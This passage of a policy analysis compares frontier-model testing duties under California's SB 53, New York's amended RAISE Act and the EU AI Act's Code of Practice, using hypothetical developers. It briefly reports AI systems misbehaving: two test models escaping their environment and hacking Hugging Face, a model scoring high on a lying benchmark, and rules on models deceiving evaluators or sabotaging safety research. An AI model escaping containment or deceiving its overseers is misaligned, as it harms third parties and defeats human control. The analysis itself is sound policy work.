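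Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. That would support a testing duty only if testing were one of those purposes, and the legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency". The better reading is that SB 53 does not require any particular developer to run a model evaluation. But if a developer promises one in its framework, its duty to comply with the framework makes that promise legally binding.

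### Two developers that skip the same test

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, have each published a framework that covers all ten topics. In its framework, Alder commits to testing every new model on laboratory troubleshooting tasks before release, using a version that does not refuse requests. If the model scores above 50%, Alder will not release it without a biology filter that outside testers have tried to defeat. In its own framework, Birch says only that it "conducts evaluations where appropriate".

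Both companies fall behind schedule and release a model without running the laboratory tasks. Alder has broken the law and Birch probably hasn't.

| What happens | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| It skips the laboratory tasks | Breach of its own framework | No breach if it judged the tasks inappropriate |
| It reports honestly that it skipped them | Still in breach | Complies |
| It knowingly reports that it ran them | A second breach, for a false statement | Breach, for a false statement |
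| It runs them, the model scores 80%, and it releases the model without a filter | Breach of its own framework | No breach |
| It runs them badly and gets a misleadingly low score | Breach only if its framework promised better testing | No breach |

The Attorney General could prove Alder's breach by comparing its framework with its test records. A breach by Birch would be harder to prove. An email showing that nobody at Birch had considered whether a test was appropriate might help, but Birch could still argue that its framework did not require a formal decision.

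The 80% score does not matter under the statute itself, which sets no pass mark for models, specifies no test method and requires no minimum quality of framework. Alder's 50% limit has legal force only because Alder adopted it.

Alder could also drop its promise to run the test. The law gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so Alder might delete the test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. It would have to make the change before the release, and even then a court might not accept the unpublished version as the framework in force, since the law requires a developer to publish the framework it follows. Alder's legal position would be stronger if it published the change first. It would have to publish a justification with the change, but no official would have to find it convincing.

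Alder therefore takes on more legal risk than Birch by being more careful, although anyone who reads both frameworks can ask the company why Birch's contains so little.

### Penalties and how anyone would find a breach

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, according to the full text of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It applies to four kinds of violation: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting a critical safety incident, and not complying with the developer's "own frontier AI framework".

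This list covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under this clause. The list also omits the yearly review, so a large developer that skipped the review would risk a penalty mainly if it had promised one in its framework.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was close to $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. Several violations could cost more, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. But if a delay for further testing would cost $200 million in sales, a single fine would not be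 a strong reason to wait.

The Act doesn't provide for routine inspections or audits of developers, which could reveal breaches. It also has no general requirement to keep test records, although a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

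An employee may be the only person who knows that a company skipped a test. SB 53 protects employees who report violations if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover outside red-teamers, who might also notice a skipped test.

### What developers have promised to test

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Its framework describes how it evaluates risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic had endorsed the bill, partly because it gave developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

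Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law instead of using its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the new document defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter ones. Even so, Alder's lawyers would probably recommend the arrangement she describes, which keeps the ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't enforce.

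OpenAI also has two documents. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its obligations in California and the European Union, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for managing the most serious risks. The governance framework commits OpenAI fairly clearly to testing. Before deployment, covered models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" that estimate whether they have reached a new tier of risk, based on performance levels that OpenAI sets in advance. If OpenAI released a covered model without running any of these evaluations, it would appear to breach its own framework and therefore SB 53.

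The framework leaves OpenAI much more discretion over how to test and what to do with the results. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI does not publish the scores that would indicate this. It makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and "may" consult outside experts. One useful rule in the framework is that OpenAI treats the ability it draws out in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more from the model.

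xAI's plan of August 2025 included a much more precise promise. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If xAI had made the same promise in a binding framework in 2026, the Attorney General would have had a number to enforce, but would still have had to show that the limit covered coding models.

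In February 2026, Google faced a dispute over when a changed model needs new tests. Its safety framework called for evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google then updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied, and later that it had also run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, so similar disputes could determine whether the public sees any results.

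### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated it as the first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project alleged that this classification required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

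OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was clear and did not support OpenAI.

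Whether OpenAI complied may depend on how a sentence it wrote in its own framework is interpreted. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, the remaining question is whether its indirect tests were good enough, and the statute has no standard for judging that. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI breached its framework however good those tests were. Only a court could settle the dispute, and only if the Attorney General sued. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

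In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more breaches, involving a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI had published its governance framework, which sets out risk tiers. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no mention of these tiers in the three system cards. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework that rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The Midas Project pointed out, however, that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

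The missing tiers don't prove a breach on their own. The governance framework commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and does not clearly promise to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI may have assessed loss of control internally, but clause (c)(2) would then require the transparency report to summarize that assessment and its results. If OpenAI did not assess loss of control, it would need to explain how that fits with a framework in which it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to know which explanation is correct.

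The Attorney General does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 in either case.

### Failures during testing

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this itself. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

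Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer can therefore discover a serious problem during testing without having to report it as an incident. It also doesn't need to publish a transparency report until it releases the model, and giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as a release.

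OpenAI has proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, said that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

### Management-based regulation or disclosure law

Many commentators describe SB 53 as a disclosure law. Its title begins with "Transparency", and most of its clauses on frontier models specify what companies must publish or report. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California as relying on transparency and disclosure rather than control or restrictions on capabilities. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic welcomed "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with those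 of New York and Illinois as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The case for calling SB 53 management-based rests on the duty to "write, implement, comply with" a framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues emphasise that companies design and implement their own risk management, which is the main feature of management-based regulation.

SB 53 is a management-based law with disclosure rules attached, because it requires developers to comply with their frameworks. If Alder skipped a test that its framework required, it could report this openly and still be in breach. Under a pure disclosure rule such as the Toxics Release Inventory, a developer that published everything accurately would have complied.

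SB 53 is a light version of management-based regulation. A developer must publish its framework and follow it, but the developer decides how demanding to make it, and the law doesn't require an official to approve it or an auditor to check it. For Birch, whose framework promises almost nothing about testing, SB 53 works much like a disclosure law. A developer in Alder's position can reduce its testing commitments most of the way to Birch's level by rewriting its framework and publishing its reasons.

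## New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53, but the amended version is close to a copy of it. The legislature passed the original in June 2025 with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

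In New York, this procedure is called a chapter amendment. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, explain that Hochul often agrees to sign a bill rather than veto it if lawmakers promise to change it straight afterwards. The first version of the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. On a literal reading, the ban was in force for about a week before the replacement removed it.

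### The version of June 2025

The first version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Its term for the worst outcomes was "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text, and its main duties sort as follows:

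| Duty | Type | Proof of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Performance-based, governing the model | Evidence that the risk was unreasonable, even if no harm followed |
| Implement appropriate safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk | Performance-based, governing the model | Evidence that the safeguards left an unreasonable risk |
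| Write and implement a safety and security protocol | Management-based, governing the test and the model | A protocol without the required content, or staff who did not carry it out |
| Keep records of tests that would let a third party replicate them | Prescriptive, governing the records of the test | A missing record, or one too thin to repeat the test from |
| Publish the protocol, with redactions, and send it to the state | Disclosure | No protocol on the website |

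The ban was a loose performance standard that set no numerical limit and prescribed no test method. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes it as a way to make companies follow their own policies, because a company could not release a model that its own tests had found too dangerous. But the ban as written applied regardless of what the tests found, so a developer could also have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model after a poor test missed the danger.

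The first version of the act required developers to implement a protocol, which had to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. The procedure also had to cover whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. The first version therefore required testing but let developers choose the tests.

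It also required the protocol to contain protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could therefore have argued that a protocol was inadequate even if the developer had followed it fully, an argument that SB 53 does not allow.

#### The replication records

The developer had to keep enough information about its tests and results for a third party to repeat the procedure. In the virology example, that would mean recording the questions, the model version, any tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scoring method. Without the scoring method, a second team testing a model that guessed at random would not know whether to expect 25% or 94%.

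The developer had to keep these records for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. But it had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible" and did not have to publish it. The state could demand to see the protocol, but the Act gave it no similar right to the test records, so the Attorney General might have needed an investigation or a lawsuit to get them. Replicating a test would also have shown only that the developer had reported it accurately, because a bad test gives the same misleading score when repeated.

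Even so, the records could have helped the Attorney General enforce the ban, because they would have preserved the results of the tests the protocol required. If a model had scored 80% on laboratory troubleshooting and the developer had released it without a filter, the Attorney General could have used those records as evidence that the risk was unreasonable.

### Why the ban disappeared

Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The trade group NetChoice had similarly objected in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) that terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" were vague.

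They had a point, because a developer could not have known in advance how much risk the Act allowed. But courts apply words like "reasonable" to companies in many other areas of law. And the amendment removed the duty instead of making it more specific, and the remaining text does not define acceptable risk.

Industry groups also objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. NetChoice compared this to blaming a carmaker for a speeding driver. CCIA (2025), another trade association, said developers would be liable for uses they could not control. The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, agreed.

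The first version was narrower than these objections suggest. A harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. A developer that released a model with a well-tested biology filter would have had a good defence if an attacker found an unexpected way around it. Victims also could not sue under the Act.

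The Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted a stronger law partly because they were concerned about biological weapons. When the Senate passed the bill, its announcement, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

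The governor opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won some changes to it but could not keep the ban or the spending test that determined which companies the law covers. Without that test, a developer with billions in investment but little revenue can now avoid most of the duties. Gounardes still called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

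The first version prescribed no test method, but its ban went well beyond transparency. Some supporters had played this down. In Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), a group of parents wrote that the bill, like SB 53, "relies on transparency rather than prescriptive mandates".

### The replacement and California's law

The amendment repealed the entire first version and adopted SB 53's structure, including its ten framework topics. The full text is in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

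| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Developer's plan | Must describe the testing procedure in detail and contain protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten topics | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics |
| Evidence of testing | Records that allow replication | Published summaries of assessments and results | Published summaries of assessments and results |
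| Who must have a plan | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
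| General power to make rules | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None |

City & State reported that, instead of the ban, developers would have to include a warning in their safety plans. The final text does not require this. The closest clause requires the framework to cover how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

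The sponsors added the words "in detail" and "handles" to California's wording, which makes an empty plan harder to defend. Birch, the developer whose framework says only that it "conducts evaluations where appropriate", would struggle to call that a detailed description. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so Birch might have to pay even if it had followed its framework.

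But Birch could fix this without running any tests. It could write three pages explaining that a four-person committee meets before each release, reads a memo and votes on whether an evaluation is appropriate. Those pages would be detailed and would describe how Birch handles the topic. The amended Act, like SB 53, has no clause that directly requires an evaluation, and it no longer explicitly requires a testing procedure.

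Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires developers to submit only summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York controls the timing more tightly than SB 53 does, because the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Some accounts make the reporting duties sound stronger than they are. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), for example, lists a duty to file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks.

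As in California, the penalties explicitly cover a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The higher maximum for repeat violations makes little difference to a company weighing a delay that would cost $200 million, because even at the maximum rate the penalties would exceed that sum only after 68 violations, compared with eight under the first version. The first version also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a release, while the amended Act provides only for monetary penalties.

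### The New York office

A bigger difference from California is New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Large developers fund its work on the Act through fees. The office receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law.

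A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the costs. This requirement works more like company registration than approval regulation. The statement identifies the developer, its offices, its main owners and three people the state can contact. It doesn't have to include any test results, and the Act gives DIGIT no power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

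### Whether DIGIT could regulate the quality of tests

Section 1429 of the amended Act lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this authority broad and contrasts it with California's law.

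How far the power reaches depends on what DIGIT tries to do with it:

| Possible rule | Best support in the Act | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Report the model version, tools, number of attempts and scoring method for each evaluation | The power to add reporting requirements | Strong |
| State in the framework which tests the developer uses for each threshold, if any | The duty to describe thresholds "in detail" | Fairly strong |
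| Test a version of the model that does not refuse requests | The general power to implement the Act | Doubtful |
| Do not release a model that scores above 50% | None | Very weak |

The argument for a rule on test quality, such as the third one, starts from the Act's purpose. Section 1429 mentions safety as well as transparency, and the legislature found that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". A framework must cover how the developer assesses its thresholds, and a test that measures only refusals may not assess them. DIGIT could therefore argue that a minimum standard for tests merely implements an existing duty under the Act. DWT says the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

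The arguments against such a rule are stronger. If the general power already let DIGIT create new safety duties, the legislature would hardly have needed to mention extra reporting separately. The legislature also repealed a version of the Act that required a testing procedure and adequate protections, so a company could argue that DIGIT was restoring by regulation requirements that legislators had removed. New York courts take this kind of argument seriously. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a health agency had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any.

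A DIGIT rule on how to run a test would also be difficult to enforce, because the Attorney General's penalties cover the same four kinds of violation as California's, and breaking such a rule is not one of them. A reporting rule avoids this problem, because a developer that left out the required information would have filed a non-compliant document, which the penalties do cover.

DIGIT can therefore probably make developers reveal how good their tests are, but probably can't make them run better ones. Even so, a reporting rule could bring back much of the information in the abandoned replication records and, unlike the first version of the Act, require developers to send it to the state. If Birch had to report that it tested only a model that refused every question, DIGIT's experts would know that its score of zero meant little.

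DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule on model evaluation by late November 2026. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously headed compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and that a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act.

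Hochul has also become more interested in strict rules since she negotiated the ban's removal. At the September announcement, she said the state was considering ways to strengthen the Act, including a "kill switch" to shut down a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a significant about-face. New York may also have to defend the existing law, since DWT considers it a prime target for a federal challenge under President Trump's December 2025 order against restrictive state AI laws.

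## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models, which neither California nor New York does. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, can try to show otherwise.

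### The testing duty in Article 55

The European Union's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

| Duty | Type | Who sets the standard | Proof of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing | Prescriptive, governing the test | The legislature ordered the test, but outside bodies and current practice supply its content | No evaluation, no record of adversarial testing, or methods well behind the best available |
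| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Closest to management-based | The provider at first, then the Commission if it disagrees | No assessment, or a serious risk that the provider left alone |
| (c) Track, document and report serious incidents | Disclosure to a regulator | The legislature | An incident that the provider did not report, or reported late |
| (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model | Performance-based, with loose wording | The legislature chose the word "adequate", and the provider and the Commission interpret it | Protection too weak for the model |

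Clause (a) makes testing compulsory. If Birch, the developer with the nearly empty framework, released a covered model in Europe without evaluating it, it would breach the clause whatever its framework promised. The Commission could prove the breach by showing that Birch had no test results.

The clause is prescriptive because it requires a specific act, and the provider may not substitute another. It is unusually open for a prescriptive rule, because it requires adversarial testing but does not specify the tasks, the number of attempts or the version of the model to test, and sets no maximum score. If the testing showed that a model scored 80% on laboratory troubleshooting, the provider would have satisfied clause (a) by doing the test. Clause (b) would then require the provider to mitigate the risk, but it sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

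The clause also sets no date for the test. Under recital 114, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but the recital is not binding by itself, though it helps courts interpret the Act.

Because the duty refers to the state of the art, its requirements can change with the technology without an amendment to the law. A provider could reasonably have relied on Cybench, the hacking test, when it appeared in 2024. Cybench is now too easy for the best models, so a provider that used it alone would struggle to argue that its evaluation reflected the state of the art. The drawback is that providers have to judge for themselves when a method is out of date.

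The requirements that protocols be standardised and that they reflect the state of the art can also conflict. Researchers tend to standardise a protocol after several groups have used it and agreed on how to run it, and by then it may be too easy for the best models. A provider with a new laboratory troubleshooting test could defend it as state of the art but not as standardised. Article 55 doesn't give priority to either requirement.

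### Three ways to show compliance

A provider can fill in the content of Article 55 from three sources outside the statute, and each has a different legal effect.

| Source | Who writes it | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice under Article 56 | Experts appointed by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models | A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published | Available since July 2025 |
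| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A provider that complies with it is presumed to comply with the Act, as far as the standard covers the duty | None appears to cover Article 55 |
| Alternative adequate means | The provider | The provider must convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate | Open to any provider |

If a harmonised standard existed, a provider that followed it would have a presumption of conformity, and the Commission would have to prove that the provider had broken the law. Following the Code gives a provider good evidence of compliance but no such presumption. That evidence became stronger on 1 August 2025, when the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate.

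Signing the Code is voluntary. In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with Article 55. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission told them to expect more requests for information and suggested that they compare their own measures with the Code's, so the Code influences what the Commission expects even from companies that rejected it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

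The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, but not merely for departing from the Code, so it would have to show that the departure meant the provider failed to comply with Article 55. But in California, Alder breaches SB 53 if it skips a test it promised to run, whether or not the test mattered.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 can reinforce each other. If OpenAI put a testing promise in its joint governance framework in order to follow the voluntary European Code, California's Attorney General could enforce that promise under SB 53.

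### How the Safety and Security chapter works

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains ten commitments and four appendices. It requires a planning cycle like that of other management-based rules, but it specifies much more of the cycle's content than California or New York does.

#### The framework and the list of risks

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will assess and control systemic risk. The framework must state when the company will run quick tests during development, what levels of risk it recognises, what safeguards each level requires and when it expects its models to reach the next level. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework.

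METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for such a framework, with example wording and blank sections for a company to complete (METR, 2025). A template makes a company less likely to forget a topic, but it also makes it easier to produce a document that looks complete without much thought. For that reason, METR's warning that the template is not necessarily its idea of a good framework is important.

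The signatory must review its framework at least once a year, checking both whether it has complied with the framework, which the Code calls adherence, and whether the framework is adequate. SB 53 requires a yearly review but does not specify either check. But the company carries out the European review itself, so the adequacy check could repeat the company's original mistakes.

Next, the signatory identifies the risks its model poses. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory also needs a process for finding other systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues found no such process in any of the plans they scored. The signatory then writes scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm. Birch would have to include biological weapons and explain how a novice might use its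 model to cause harm.

#### The evaluation

The signatory then evaluates the model for each risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. It may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. This exception makes sense for weaker models, since a test that is too easy for the most capable models may still be enough to rule out the risk in a weaker one.

Appendix 3 contains most of the detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix's requirements on elicitation. Tests must minimise the risk that evaluators underestimate a model's abilities or that the model deceives them. They must also match what potential attackers could achieve and the model's expected conditions of use. The appendix lists extra computing time, search or software tools, further training and better prompts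 as examples of how to do this.

A test of a model that refuses every question, which the invented virology clause allowed, would fall short of these requirements.

#### The decision to accept the risk

After the evaluation, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code lets the provider define its own risk tiers, such as "scores above 50% on laboratory troubleshooting", and sets no pass mark. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must also explain why its tiers lead to acceptable risk and add a safety margin for errors in testing, safeguards that work less well than expected, and later improvements to the model.

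If the provider decides the risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed as planned. It can add a biology filter, restrict who uses the model or withhold it, and must then assess the risk again. This rule constrains a provider that takes its criteria seriously more than one that chose convenient criteria.

Suppose Birch sets its tier at 99%. The tier is measurable and Birch's model has not reached it, so Birch has met those two requirements. But Birch must also justify the number to the AI Office, whose experts could ask why a model that scores 98% would be safe. If Birch had no good answer, the Commission could argue that Birch had not properly assessed and mitigated the risk under Article 55. Neither US state gives an official a comparable basis for challenging a threshold. The Commission would still have to make that argument without a legal limit on acceptable risk, and Birch could bring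 its own experts.

#### The report to the AI Office

The provider records its tests, results and reasons for proceeding in a Safety and Security Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must give the AI Office this report before they put the model on the market, although the Code allows a short delay if the provider sends an interim report first. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a provider that hears nothing can release its model.

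The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model refused 90% of the questions, five samples would almost certainly reveal the problem. A fault that spoiled 5% of the answers would appear in five samples only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would help if it already suspected something.

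A provider must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. These updates catch some changes that a test before release would miss, such as a new search tool that makes the model more useful to a novice. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because the Code requires providers to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

#### Outside evaluators

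Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators need suitable expertise and enough access to do the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of that access, including the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The first of two exemptions is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To use it, the provider compares the two models' design, risk scenarios and benchmark scores. An easy benchmark could hide a large difference between the models, so the Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, but the provider is the first to judge which benchmarks qualify.

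The second exemption applies to providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. They may then proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often providers could use this exemption depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "qualified" and "independent". The AI Office held a workshop on both terms and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

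### Sorting the evaluation measures

The chapter as a whole is management-based, but its individual measures on evaluation include all three types.

| Type | Measure | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Include open-ended testing as well as set tasks | Whether the provider did any |
| Prescriptive | Have outside evaluators test the model, unless an exemption applies | Whether outsiders tested it |
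| Prescriptive | Report at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | The number of samples and how the provider chose them |
| Management-based | Choose and justify the points in development that trigger lighter tests | The framework, compared with the dates of the tests |
| Management-based | Choose methods that suit the model and the risk | The provider's reasons for its choice |
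| Management-based | Give the evaluation team adequate time, access and computing power | The team's plan and resources |
| Outcome-setting | Minimise the risk that tests understate the model's abilities | Whether a better test gets a higher score |
| Outcome-setting | Produce results that others can reproduce | Whether a second team gets a similar score |

The outcome-setting measures apply to the test rather than the model. They describe what a good evaluation achieves and let the provider decide how to achieve it. No measure in the chapter prohibits releasing a model that scores above a particular level, unless the provider has adopted that level itself.

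An inspector can check the prescriptive measures by reading the provider's documentation. Measures that set an outcome are harder to check because nobody knows a model's true ability, so nobody can measure how far a test fell short of it. The best evidence would come from a second test. If a provider reported that its model scored 30% on a set of troubleshooting tasks and the AI Office reached 60% on the same tasks with better tools, the provider would struggle to claim that it had minimised the risk of understating the model's ability.

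Some numbers in the chapter are only guides. For example, the appendix indicates that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, but a provider can allow less if it has a good reason.

The Code's drafters considered including key performance indicators, measurable signs that a company was meeting each commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) omitted these indicators, said not to expect them in the final version and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This gave companies more room to change their tests as methods improved, but it also left the AI Office with more documents to interpret and fewer results it could count.

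The European Commission has since added guidance on how to interpret some of the Code's management-based parts. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It identifies four responsibilities to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It also includes a detailed checklist. A company could follow the Code without adopting every item, but companies tend to follow a checklist published by the regulator, so a management-based measure can gradually become more prescriptive.

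### High-risk systems and thresholds set in advance

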